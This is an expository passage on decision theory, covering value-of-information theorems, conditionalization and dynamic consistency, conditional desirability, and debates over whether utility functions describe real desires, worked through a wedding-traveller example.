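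Kosoy replies most directly by changing the agent's beliefs about the button. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day $n$ exactly when the program stops after $n$ steps. Anyone can simulate this for as many days as they like. But the probability $p$ that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program ever stops, known as Chaitin's constant. No program can calculate this number to arbitrary accuracy, so no program can calculate the desirability of the situation, $20p - 10$, to arbitrary accuracy either. Ranking events instead of worlds makes Demski's original example manageable, but whether the agent can calculate what her options are worth still depends on what she believes.

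## How evidence changes expected utility

Suppose the traveller can check a weather forecast before choosing her ticket. The forecast may change which ticket looks better, but it won't change how much she wants to see the ceremony. In expected utility theory, evidence changes the probabilities of outcomes but not their utilities. Each ticket's expected utility changes because it depends on those probabilities.

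The rule for changing the probabilities is conditionalization. When an agent learns that $E$ is true, she replaces the probability of every proposition $S$ with its probability given $E$:

$$P_E(S) = P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(S \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}.$$

The expected utility of an option $A$ becomes

$$EU(A \mid E) = \sum_o P(o \mid E)\,u(o),$$

where $P(o \mid E)$ is the probability of outcome $o$, given $E$, if she takes $A$.

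Only the utilities of fully described outcomes stay fixed when the evidence changes. Suppose the couple will serve dinner in a tent. The dinner has a utility of 0.7 for the traveller if the tent is dry and 0.2 if it leaks, and she thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a leak. Her 0.6 for the dinner is then a weighted average, $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2$. If she learns that the tent leaks, the dinner's expected utility falls to 0.2, but her utilities for dinner in a dry tent and dinner in a leaking one stay the same. Evidence about what is worth wanting might change those too.

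### Checking the forecast

As before, the probability of a storm is 0.3, and the traveller's utilities for the ceremony, the dinner and absence are 1, 0.6 and 0. The forecaster predicts a storm with probability 0.8 if one is coming and 0.1 if not. This gives four possible combinations:

| | Storm comes | No storm comes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster predicts a storm | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.31 |
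| Forecaster predicts no storm | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.69 |

If the forecaster predicts a storm, only the top row is still possible. The flight reaches the ceremony only if no storm comes, so

$$EU(\text{flight} \mid \text{storm predicted}) = \frac{0.07}{0.31} \approx 0.23,$$

$$EU(\text{flight} \mid \text{no storm predicted}) = \frac{0.63}{0.69} \approx 0.91.$$

The train is worth 0.6 either way. The traveller should therefore take the train if the forecaster predicts a storm and fly otherwise.

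The flight's two possible values after the forecast, weighted by their probabilities, add up to $0.07 + 0.63 = 0.7$, its value before she checks. This equality holds for any option when the agent conditionalizes, so she cannot expect the forecast to make the flight look better or worse. Skyrms puts it this way in *The Value of Knowledge*: "If you know where you're going, you're already there." For example, if she were certain that the forecaster would predict a storm, she should already value the flight at 0.23.

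She can expect to choose better, though. If she checks the forecast and then picks the better ticket, her expected utility is

$$0.31 \times 0.6 + 0.69 \times 0.913 = 0.816,$$

compared with 0.7 if she books the flight without checking. The forecast is worth 0.116 to her. She would check it even if doing so carried a 14% risk of missing the wedding altogether, since $0.86 \times 0.816$ is still slightly more than 0.7.

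The forecast can also leave her worse off. With probability 0.07, the forecaster predicts a storm that never comes, and she settles for the dinner when she could have seen the ceremony, a loss of 0.4. With probability 0.24, the forecaster correctly predicts a storm, and she gets to the dinner instead of missing the wedding, a gain of 0.6. In the remaining cases she flies, as she would have without the forecast. Her average gain is $0.24 \times 0.6 - 0.07 \times 0.4 = 0.116$.

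If a less reliable forecaster predicted a storm with probability 0.4 when one was coming and 0.3 when it wasn't, the flight would still have an expected utility of about 0.64 after a storm warning. She would fly whatever the forecaster predicted, so she would gain nothing by checking.

### Why free evidence never looks harmful in advance

The forecast illustrates a general theorem that waiting for free evidence never has a lower expected utility than choosing immediately, as calculated before the agent learns what the evidence is. Philosophers usually credit the theorem to a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it back much further. Frank Ramsey proved a version in a note he never published. The Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published another version in 1931, after a year in Cambridge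 during which she probably read Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* in manuscript.

Hosiasson wanted to know why people prefer probabilities that take more facts into account. Somebody draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down, so the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then an observer notices a mark on its back and recalls that only one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king. Both figures are correct for the information behind them, so it is not obvious why 1/5 is better to use. Hosiasson answered that a person who bets using the fuller information can expect to gain at least as much as one who bets without it.

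The following proof takes the form that Good made familiar. Let $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ be the agent's options, and let $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ be the things she might learn, exactly one of which is true.

1. Each option's expected utility is the average of what it would be after each piece of evidence:

$$EU(A_j) = \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j \mid E_k).$$

2. If she chooses now, she takes the option for which this average is highest. Call it $A^*$. Then

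$$EU(\text{choose now}) = \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A^* \mid E_k).$$

3. If she waits, she takes whichever option is best given what she learns:

$$EU(\text{wait}) = \sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k).$$

4. Given any $E_k$, the best option is at least as good as $A^*$, because $A^*$ is one of the options. Every term in step 3 is therefore at least as large as the matching term in step 2, so waiting is at least as good as choosing now.

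Waiting is strictly better if there is some chance that she will learn something after which $A^*$ is no longer one of the best options. The same reasoning shows that more detailed evidence is worth at least as much as less detailed evidence, if both are free.

Ramsey's version was a curve, which is easy to draw for the traveller. Let $p$ be her probability that no storm will come. The better of her two tickets is worth 0.6 when $p$ is at most 0.6, and $p$ when it is higher, so the curve is flat and then rises. The forecast will change $p$ to either 0.23 or 0.91. A straight line between those two points on the curve passes above the bend, and at her present $p$ of 0.7 the line's height is 0.816, while the curve's is 0.7. Because the curve never bends downwards, no such line can pass below it.

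Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, explains the gain in another way. Checking the forecast gives the traveller an option she can't buy as a ticket: taking the train if the forecaster predicts a storm and the flight if not. If an airline sold a flexible ticket with those terms at no extra cost, the forecast would be worth nothing to her.

### What the proof assumes

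The proof assumes that gathering the evidence does not change the options. Skyrms shows how this can fail with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to make sure that it is, so it can't be lit when it is needed. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in which the evidence makes an option less appealing without destroying it. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. A free plot summary would tell her who the villain is, and she would then prefer the biography, so she does better not to read the summary.

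The theorem survives if reading the novel with and without knowing the ending are different acts, but only because it compares choices from the same set of options, and the summary has removed one of them. Schwarz finds a deeper problem. The reader learns who the villain is and also learns that she knows it, and the second fact spoils the book. Everything she might learn from the summary includes the fact that she knows the ending, so the things she might learn don't cover the possibility that she stays ignorant of it. Schwarz argues that this happens whenever anyone learns anything. It makes little difference to the traveller, who doesn't care about knowing the forecast for its own sake, but it matters whenever ignorance is part of what someone enjoys.

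The agent must also be sure that she will respond to the evidence properly. Skyrms imagines two people who have no reason to want evidence. One is a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions and then picks the worst option.

Evidence does not have to come as a clear statement like "the forecaster predicts a storm". The traveller might glance at the sky and become less confident without being able to say what she saw. Skyrms proves that the theorem still holds if she trusts her later opinion in the following sense:

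$$P(q \mid \text{her later probability for } q \text{ is } x) = x.$$

Ulysses did not trust his later opinion in this way. He expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, but he did not think this would make them any safer. He was right to make sure he could not act on that belief.

True evidence can lower an agent's expected utility if the propositions she might learn overlap. In an example of Pettigrew's, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The agent can then accept a bet that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Her current expected utility for the bet is $(3 - 2 - 2)/3 = -1/3$, so she would refuse it now. But if she conditionalizes on what the owner says, the probability of teal rises to 1/2 in either case, and the bet appears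 to be worth 1/2. She would then accept it, so by her current probabilities she does better not to ask.

She can avoid this by conditionalizing on the fact that the owner said the words instead of on the words themselves. He says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so after hearing that she should refuse the bet. After "rose or teal" she should accept it, and asking is now worth 1/3 to her. Pettigrew reports a general proof by Miriam Schoenfield that policies of this kind have the highest expected utility. But they may not always be available. In an example from Timothy Williamson, someone looks at a clock with one hand and no numbers, and can tell where the hand points only to within one hour on either side. If it points to 2, she learns that it points to 1, 2 or 3, but she doesn't know that this is exactly what she has learned. Looking helps her if she is betting on which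 half of the dial the hand is in, but it hurts her if she is betting on whether the hour is odd or even, because two of the three hours she can't rule out always have the wrong parity.

Finally, the agent must maximize expected utility. Take the cautious Allais chooser from earlier, whose utilities for nothing, 100 million and 500 million francs are 0, 1 and 2. She gives a probability $p$ the weight $p^2$, as Buchak's theory allows. Option 1, a certain 100 million, is worth 1 to her, and option 2 is worth 0.9901. Suppose she can find out before choosing whether her ticket number is between 1 and 11. If it is, option 2 gives her a 10/11 chance of 500 million, which is worth $(10/11)^2 \times 2 \approx 1.65$, so she takes it. If it isn't, both options pay 100 million. Finding out therefore gives her the same overall chances as option 2. Before she finds out, she likes those chances less than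 option 1, so she would pay a little to stay ignorant. Supporters of expected utility count this against Buchak's theory. A supporter of Buchak can reply that someone who dislikes risk has a reason to avoid information that would lead her to take a risk.

### When choosing is itself evidence

The most disputed exceptions arise when an agent's choice is evidence about something it does not cause. In evidential decision theory, the agent evaluates an act $A$ by conditionalizing on the news that she performs it, so a state $K$ gets the weight $P(K \mid A)$. In causal decision theory, she evaluates the act by what it would bring about, so states it cannot affect keep their present weight, $P(K)$. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding \$1,000. The opaque box holds \$1,000,000 if a predictor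 expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Suppose he is right 90% of the time, and treat dollars as utilities. In evidential theory, taking one box is worth $0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000$ and taking both is worth $0.1 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 101{,}000$, so she should take one. In causal theory, the million has the same probability whichever she chooses, so taking both is worth \$1,000 more and she should take both.

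Suppose the predictor lets her look inside the opaque box before she chooses, and is equally accurate about people who look. Whatever she sees, taking both boxes then gets her an extra \$1,000, so even evidential decision theory recommends it. But people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty. An evidential decision theorist therefore expects \$101,000 if she looks and \$900,000 if she doesn't, and would pay up to \$799,000 to avoid free information. Skyrms concludes that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory. Whether this is an objection to the theory depends on one's view of Newcomb's problem, since the reasoning that favours taking one box also favours refusing to look.

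Skyrms argued that the theorem does hold in causal decision theory, but Schwarz gives two counterexamples. In the first, an agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining, which has no bearing on what the boxes contain. A reliable predictor has put \$1 in the black box if she expected him to look, or \$2 in the white box if she expected him not to, and has left the other box empty. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If he doesn't look, he will take the white box, which is worth \$1 on average by his present probabilities. If he does look, he will conclude that the predictor expected him to, and will take the black box, which is worth only \$0.50 by his present probabilities. Looking gives him evidence about the prediction, but this evidence is misleading because his own choice produced it.

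In the second case, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent is disposed to pick and has put \$1 in that box. Somebody offers the agent a 90% reliable note naming the box with the dollar. If he ignores the note, he can expect to get the dollar, because the psychologist has foreseen his choice. If he reads it, he will follow it and expect \$0.90. The proof fails here at step 2, which assumes that choosing now is worth as much as the best option. The agent may think that each box has an even chance of holding the dollar, so that each option is worth \$0.50 to him, and still be confident that whichever he picks will be the right one.

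Pettigrew describes a recent theorem by Michael Nielsen that shows when the result still holds. The theorem covers all theories that evaluate an act by how probable each possible world is on the supposition that the agent performs it. Free evidence is never harmful if, and only if, the agent learns by conditionalizing and makes suppositions by imaging, which moves the probability of each world where she does not perform the act to worlds where she does. Some forms of causal decision theory use imaging, but evidential decision theory does not. Nielsen's formulas assume that the decision to wait is uninformative and that the value of choosing now equals the value of the best option. Each of Schwarz's two cases violates one of these assumptions, so they do not contradict the theorem.

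### Why conditionalize?

The theorem assumes that the agent conditionalizes, but this assumption also needs a defence. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, consider dynamic consistency the primary justification for conditionalizing. An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan she judged best in advance still seems best to her when the time comes to carry it out.

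Before checking the forecast, the traveller has four possible plans:

| If storm predicted | If no storm predicted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Flight | 0.816 |
| Flight | Flight | 0.7 |
| Train | Train | 0.6 |
| Flight | Train | 0.484 |

Suppose she adopts the first plan but tends to discount bad news. When the forecaster predicts a storm, she lowers her probability of good weather from 0.7 to only 0.65. The flight now looks better than the train, so she abandons her plan, although she had planned for this forecast.

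A smaller error would not affect this decision but would affect others. Say she lowers the probability to 0.4 instead of 0.23. She still takes the train if she can. But suppose her only alternative to the flight is a raffle for a seat in a friend's car, which gives her a 0.3 chance of reaching the ceremony. Before any storm warning, she would have planned to enter the raffle if one came, because 0.3 is more than 0.23. When the warning comes, she prefers the flight, because she now gives it a 0.4 chance.

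Any departure from conditionalization leaves room for such a reversal. Let $f$ and $g$ be two plans that have the same results if $E$ is false. Then

$$EU(f) - EU(g) = P(E)\,\big(EU(f \mid E) - EU(g \mid E)\big).$$

Before she learns whether $E$ is true, she prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when $f$ has the higher expected utility under the probabilities conditional on $E$. To keep this preference after learning $E$, whatever $f$ and $g$ are, she must use those probabilities. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that conditionalization is the only dynamically consistent rule for someone who maximizes expected utility before and after learning, with the same utilities, and whose new preferences do not depend on which options were available. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives expected utility and conditionalization together from one set of axioms about preferences before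 and after learning.

Dynamic inconsistency can also cost an agent money. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) point out in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* that an agent who foresees her own reversal may pay to prevent it. The traveller who knows she will ignore a storm warning might pay a friend to book for her, which she would not need to do if she conditionalized. Some philosophers deny that such costs show irrationality, because they see no reason why a person's earlier opinion should have authority over her later one.

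Another advantage of conditionalization is that an agent who uses it can ignore whatever might have happened but did not. Economists call this property consequentialism, which is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that expected utility with conditionalization is compatible with both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, but that people who are sensitive to ambiguity (unknown probabilities) must give up one of the two.

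Hanany and Klibanoff show the conflict with a version of an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". In each case they choose the bet whose chances they know. Suppose one of them thinks the probability of red lies between 1/4 and 5/12, and judges every bet by its worst case:

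| Bet | Lowest probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 |
| Red | 1/4 |
| Black or yellow | 7/12 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 |

Now suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she has to pick black or red. If it isn't yellow, conditionalizing puts the probability of black between 4/9 and 4/7. The lowest probability of winning is then 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so she picks black. That matches her plan if yellow pays nothing, but if yellow pays on both bets, she had planned to pick red and now changes her choice.

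Hanany and Klibanoff restore consistency by letting the range of probabilities she keeps after learning depend on her earlier plan and the options she had. She then picks black in one case and red in the other, even though her evidence and remaining choices are the same in both. The cases differ only in what she would have won if the ball had been yellow, and she knows it isn't.

Dynamic consistency is also harder to secure when an agent maximizes Jeffrey's desirability. In Jeffrey's theory a plan has to be a proposition, and Huttegger and Rothfus show that dynamic consistency depends on which proposition represents the plan. Suppose "if the forecaster predicts a storm, I take the train" means only "either the forecaster predicts no storm or I take the train". An either-or proposition can be good news just because it makes the better alternative more likely, so an agent may rank two plans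 one way before the forecast and the opposite way after the forecaster predicts a storm. They prove that this reversal doesn't happen if plans use Richard Bradley's conditionals instead, because the agent can then evaluate what she will do after each forecast separately and add up the results.

### How desirable is something you already know?

In their proof, Huttegger and Rothfus update desirabilities with a rule that Bradley proposed in *Conditional desirability* (1999). Philosophers disagree about this rule. Let $V(A)$ be the desirability of $A$. Once an agent learns or supposes that $B$ is true, how desirable is $A$? There are two candidates:

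$$V(A \text{ and } B) \qquad \text{or} \qquad V(A \text{ and } B) - V(B).$$

Bradley defends the second, and James Joyce uses the first. To compare them, suppose the traveller has already booked the flight. A certain truth again has a desirability of 0, so good news is positive and bad news is negative. Her situation is worth 0.7 on the old scale, so we subtract 0.7 from everything. Then the forecaster predicts a storm:

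| | Before the forecast | After, by $V(A \text{ and } B)$ | After, by $V(A \text{ and } B) - V(B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her situation as a whole | 0 | −0.47 | 0 |
| Reaching the ceremony | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| Missing the wedding | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.23 |

In the middle column, the ceremony is worth the same as before, but her situation has got worse. In the last column, she already knows about the storm warning, so the zero has moved to her new situation, and reaching the ceremony would now be a bigger and more welcome surprise. In both columns, reaching the ceremony is better than missing the wedding by exactly 1.

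Each candidate has an intuition behind it. In Bradley's original argument, as Schwarz presents it in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, two unrelated benefits are worth \$5 each and \$10 together. If you already had one, you would surely pay \$5 for the other, which is the value subtraction gives. But if the question is how happy you would be to find yourself with both, the answer is \$10.

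Stefánsson argues that the first candidate is wrong because it lets a proposition keep its desirability after the agent learns it. Something she already knows is not news, so its desirability should be 0. But if a proposition kept its desirability when learned and also had a desirability of 0 once known, every proposition would have a desirability of 0, which is absurd. Schwarz replies that the two claims use different scales for desirability. Take two equally likely worlds with values of $+1$ and $-1$, and suppose the agent learns she is in the second. If we keep the old scale, that world still has a desirability of $-1$ (Schwarz's text prints $+1$ by mistake). If we reset the zero point to the value of what she now knows, its desirability is 0. Schwarz compares the dispute to arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or in Fahrenheit.

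Schwarz is clearly right about the case of a single supposition. Subtracting $V(B)$ shifts the value of every $A$ by the same amount, so it changes neither the ranking nor the ratios of differences, which are all that an interval scale records. Huttegger and Rothfus's proof, for example, subtracts the same amount from the value of both plans, so the ranking would be the same without the subtraction.

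Comparing desirabilities across suppositions takes more care, because each supposition has its own zero. If the traveller supposes that she flies and moves the zero accordingly, flying has a desirability of 0, and the same happens with the train if she supposes that she takes it. She therefore cannot choose between the tickets by comparing these two values. Joyce thinks that choosing requires comparisons across suppositions, and so prefers a measure that keeps the zero fixed. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) replies that the traveller does not need such comparisons, because she can compare, from her current point of view, the situation she expects if she flies with the one she expects if she takes the train. Bradley and Joyce agree about which act she should choose.

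A theorist might want to derive desirabilities from judgments such as "I prefer $A$, supposing $B$, to $C$, supposing $D$". Bradley accepts that people can make such judgments once they have at least rough numbers for $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, but doubts that they can make them without those numbers. If he is right, the numbers cannot be derived from these judgments.

In causal decision theory, an act's value can change when the agent learns that she is performing it, even if the zero point of the utility scale stays fixed. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she initially thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. Taking both boxes then has a causal expected value of $0.5 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 501{,}000$. Once she learns that she is taking both, her probability that the box is full falls to 0.1, and the act's value falls to \$101,000, the value evidential decision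 theory assigns it from the start. Taking both is still worth \$1,000 more than taking one, so a causal decision theorist would not change her mind.

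## Whether the utility function describes what an agent is aiming at

The utilities inferred from the traveller's choices between gambles were 1 for the ceremony, 0.6 for the dinner and 0 for absence. If she obeys the axioms, she chooses exactly as someone trying to maximize the average of these numbers would. That doesn't show that she is trying to maximize it herself, since she may be thinking about the bride's feelings or how much she dislikes airports, and not about any average.

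Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a representation theorem, a proof that numbers of a certain kind can describe any preferences that obey certain axioms. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) warn against reading more into such theorems. They point out that one can represent a cash machine as a human teller who never tires, even though it is a machine.

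### The case for defining utility by preference

Constructivists hold that utility is only a summary of preferences. On their view, the traveller's 0.6 for the dinner records which gambles she would exchange for it, and there is no further fact about her mind that it could misrepresent. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, describes this as the standard interpretation of Savage's and Jeffrey's theorems. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* quotes the philosopher Patrick Maher, who called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences".

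Meacham and Weisberg reject this approach but explain its appeal. The theorem replaces vague everyday talk of wanting with exact conditions for having a certain utility function. Choices are also easier to observe than desires, since anyone can offer the traveller the dinner or a gamble and see which she takes. And the theorem shows why a theorist may use numbers at all, which is far from obvious if utility is a feeling.

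Realists think utility measures something in the agent that exists apart from her preferences and helps cause them. On their view, the traveller prefers the flight partly because of how strongly she wants to see the ceremony.

### Holmes with Moriarty's desires

Meacham and Weisberg argue against constructivism with a story about Sherlock Holmes, who at first satisfies all the axioms and maximizes expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe, and carries it out. A theorist who measured his utilities from his choices would get the same numbers as before the blow and would be wrong about what he wants.

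A constructivist may object that nobody could be in this state, because desires and preferences are too closely connected. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an extra assumption about psychology that does not follow from the theorem. They are right about the theorem, but their example is more plausible if a preference is a disposition to choose, as they assume, than if it is a judgment that one option is more desirable. It is hard to see how Holmes could want Adler in danger and still judge it more desirable that she be safe.

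The constructivist could instead claim that the numbers do in fact match people's desires. Meacham and Weisberg think ordinary behaviour counts against this. Some drivers go three miles further for petrol that is ten cents a gallon cheaper, although the extra petrol they burn costs more than they save. Many people would cross town to save \$10 on a \$50 grocery bill, but not to save \$10 on a \$2,295 computer. People also give in to temptation knowing that they are acting against their own interests.

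One can always fit such behaviour to expected utility by assuming that the driver loves a bargain, or that the temptation briefly changed the person's utilities. Meacham and Weisberg object that utility then becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". If utility includes every impulse and habit that affects a choice, the claim that people maximize it is trivial.

They also cite experiments on the Allais choices, and say that psychologists have replaced expected utility with more successful theories. That part of their case has weakened since McGranaghan and colleagues found that the leading rivals do no better over a wider range of gambles. But the objection from everyday behaviour does not depend on which theory predicts best. Someone who eats a cake she had resolved not to eat seems to have a desire that her choice does not reflect, and a utility function built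 from that choice leaves that desire out.

A more cautious constructivist might claim only that the numbers would match people's desires if their preferences did obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg answer that nobody has evidence about such people, who might reach consistent preferences in many ways. They compare this claim to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. People might become impartial by losing hunger and lust, but they might also do so through a very strong will or friendship with every sentient being.

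Constructivists can avoid all these objections by defining "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. This definition is legitimate, and it suits an economist who wants to predict which ticket the traveller will buy. It is less useful for giving advice. If the traveller follows the axioms, she already maximizes utility in this sense, so advising her to maximize it is pointless. A theorist can still advise her to follow the axioms, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that nobody needs the theorem to give that advice.

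Their example of Jones shows how much such advice leaves out. Jones believes that drinking the glass of old malt whisky in front of him would have the highest expected utility, given what he wants, but he pours it down the sink. As long as his choices form a consistent pattern, they match those of some puritan who maximizes expected utility, so they satisfy a theory that only requires consistency.

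### Other numbers for the same choices

The theorem assigns a unique probability function and an interval scale of utility only if the theorist combines them by the usual rule of multiplying and adding. Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that other rules fit the same preferences with degrees of belief that are not probabilities. In a version of Zynda's example, every probability $p$ becomes $9p + 1$, and the value of an act is no longer the sum of belief times utility. Instead, the theorist subtracts the utility once from each term:

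| | Usual description | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in no storm | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| Belief in a storm | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Belief in a certainty | 1 | 10 |
| Value of the flight | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 | (7.3 × 1 − 1) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 6.3 |
| Value of the train | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 10 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 5.4 |

The new values are always nine times the old ones, so they rank every act the same way. But the new beliefs don't behave like probabilities on any scale, because 7.3 and 3.7 add up to more than 10, the number assigned to a certainty.

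A theorist can do the same to the utilities by replacing each utility $u$ with $10^u$, so that the ceremony gets 10, the dinner 3.98 and absence 1. The theorist then values a gamble by raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The flight is worth $10^{0.7} \times 1^{0.3} = 5.01$ and the train 3.98. The ranking of all gambles is again unchanged. The traveller's choices fit both sets of numbers equally well, even though the dinner is six-tenths of the way from absence to the ceremony on the usual numbers and only a third of the way on the new ones.

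Zynda considered the response that only the features shared by all such descriptions are real. For beliefs, the only shared feature is their order. One could then say that the traveller thinks a storm less likely than fine weather, but not that she thinks it much less likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much. Most people would bet without hesitation on 2 + 2 = 4 over George W. Bush being an alien, but would have to think before choosing between a bet that Bush is an alien and a bet that Dick Cheney is. The difference in how long they take suggests that some gaps in confidence are larger than others.

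*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers realists a way to keep these gaps, using an analogy with measuring length. If we lay a two-metre rod and a three-metre rod end to end, their lengths in metres add up to 5. We could instead label each rod with 10 to the power of its length in metres. The labels would be 100 and 1,000, and the label for the combined rod would be their product, 100,000. The two systems use different rules to describe the same lengths. In the same way, the traveller's 0.6 and 3.98 represent the same fact, provided that the rule for valuing gambles changes along with the numbers. On both scales, she finds the dinner exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of the ceremony.

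The same choices can also be described in ways that differ in substance, not just notation. One description adds an attitude to risk, as Buchak's theory does, and changes the beliefs to compensate. Another lets the utility of an outcome depend on the state. The wife who was indifferent about insurance might be very confident that her husband will recover, or she might be less confident but value money more if he recovers. A constructivist sees no difference between these descriptions as long as the preferences are the same. A realist thinks that at most one of them is true of her, even if we can't tell which from her choices about insurance.

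### Starting from strength of desire

Realism fits how people ordinarily use expected utility. They start with how much they want each outcome and how likely they think it is, then work out what to choose. Realism also allows for mistakes, since Jones can fail to choose what he most wants. Realists can still use a representation theorem as a method of measurement. Bradley complains that decision theorists seldom separate measuring degrees of belief and desire from justifying claims about them. As with Ramsey's method, we can infer the strength of the traveller's desires from her choices only if we have independent reason to think that she maximizes expected utility.

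Decision times and people's own reports can be evidence about strength of desire, in addition to which option people pick. The researchers in Zurich who studied the Allais choices used decision times, and people can report that one outcome is about halfway between two others. Such evidence is rough, and it may conflict with the numbers from gambles. Eve, who disliked risk, thought the dinner was halfway between absence and the ceremony, but her choices gave it a utility of 0.6. If utility is strength of desire, the dinner's utility for her is 0.5, and she does not maximize expected utility. If its utility is 0.6, that number does not measure how strongly she desires the dinner.

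Realists also have to explain why anyone should maximize expected utility, since on their view it no longer follows from the definition of utility. One traditional answer is that it works well in the long run, because over many independent choices the total utility will very probably be close to the sum of the expected utilities. Easwaran finds this inadequate. A good series of choices can include some bad ones, and no finite series makes a good total certain. The traveller, who is going to only one wedding, may also reasonably doubt that the likely total over a thousand weddings is relevant to her choice.

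Easwaran's own approach starts with probabilities and utilities and derives which preferences an agent ought to have. It begins with a weak principle of dominance, which covers cases where one act is clearly better than another, and then adds judgments of indifference. If the agent ought to prefer $A$ to $B$ and ought to be indifferent between $B$ and $C$, she ought to prefer $A$ to $C$. Easwaran checks at each step that the new requirements don't reverse any earlier ones, so his theory derives the consistency of preferences that a representation theorem assumes.

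An argument of this kind for the traveller might go as follows.

1. Divide the possibilities into ten equally likely cases, three of them with a storm. The flight has a utility of 1 in seven cases and 0 in three. The train has 0.6 in all ten.
2. Assume that she ought to be indifferent when an amount of utility moves from one case to another that is equally likely.
3. By moving utility from the seven good cases to the three bad ones, she can turn the flight into an imaginary ticket worth 0.7 in every case. She ought to be indifferent between this ticket and the flight.
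4. The imaginary ticket beats the train in every case, so she ought to prefer it to the train. She therefore ought to prefer the flight to the train.

Anyone who agrees with the Allais choosers will reject step 2, because they think it matters whether utility goes to a case where the agent would otherwise get nothing. Easwaran considers it an advantage that critics can replace one such step without rebuilding the whole theory. The theory also allows for options that an agent can't rank. For example, an agent may find life in the army and life in the priesthood so different that neither is better and they are not equally good. Together, Easwaran's principles still yield every preference that expected utility theory requires.

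The argument works only if amounts of utility exist before the agent has any preferences between gambles. If we derived those amounts from her choices between gambles, we would already be using the conclusion that she ought to prefer the flight as evidence for them. Easwaran has therefore shown how a realist who has a measure of desire can justify the theory, but has not provided that measure.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

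Another description of the traveller's choices does without amounts of desire altogether. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, noticed that a utility function with an upper and a lower limit, scaled to run from 0 to 1, has all the mathematical properties of a cumulative probability distribution. One can therefore read the utility of an outcome $x$ as the probability that $x$ is good enough:

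$$U(x) = P(x \text{ is at least as good as } T),$$

where $T$ is a target that the agent is uncertain about. It is a threshold, so she meets it by getting any outcome at least as good as $T$. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to Savage's theory, where the probabilities are the agent's own.

For the traveller, the target is the dinner with probability 0.6 and the ceremony with probability 0.4:

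| What happens | Target is the dinner (0.6) | Target is the ceremony (0.4) | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony | Met | Met | 1 |
| Dinner only | Met | Missed | 0.6 |
| Misses the wedding | Missed | Missed | 0 |

The last column contains her utilities. To find the probability that a ticket meets the target, average that column using the ticket's own probabilities:

$$P(\text{flight meets } T) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7,$$

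$$P(\text{train meets } T) = 1 \times 0.6 = 0.6.$$

These numbers are the same as before, and so are the numbers for every other gamble over the three outcomes. For instance, the night coach again scores 0.68.

The construction works for any finite ranking. The probability that the target is a particular outcome equals that outcome's utility minus the utility of the next one down. More generally, the gap in utility between two outcomes is the probability that the higher one meets the target and the lower one misses it. Castagnoli and Li Calzi use this to explain how a utility function can carry more information than a ranking. Whether an outcome meets a given target depends only on how the two rank, but the spacing between utilities comes from the probabilities of the different targets.

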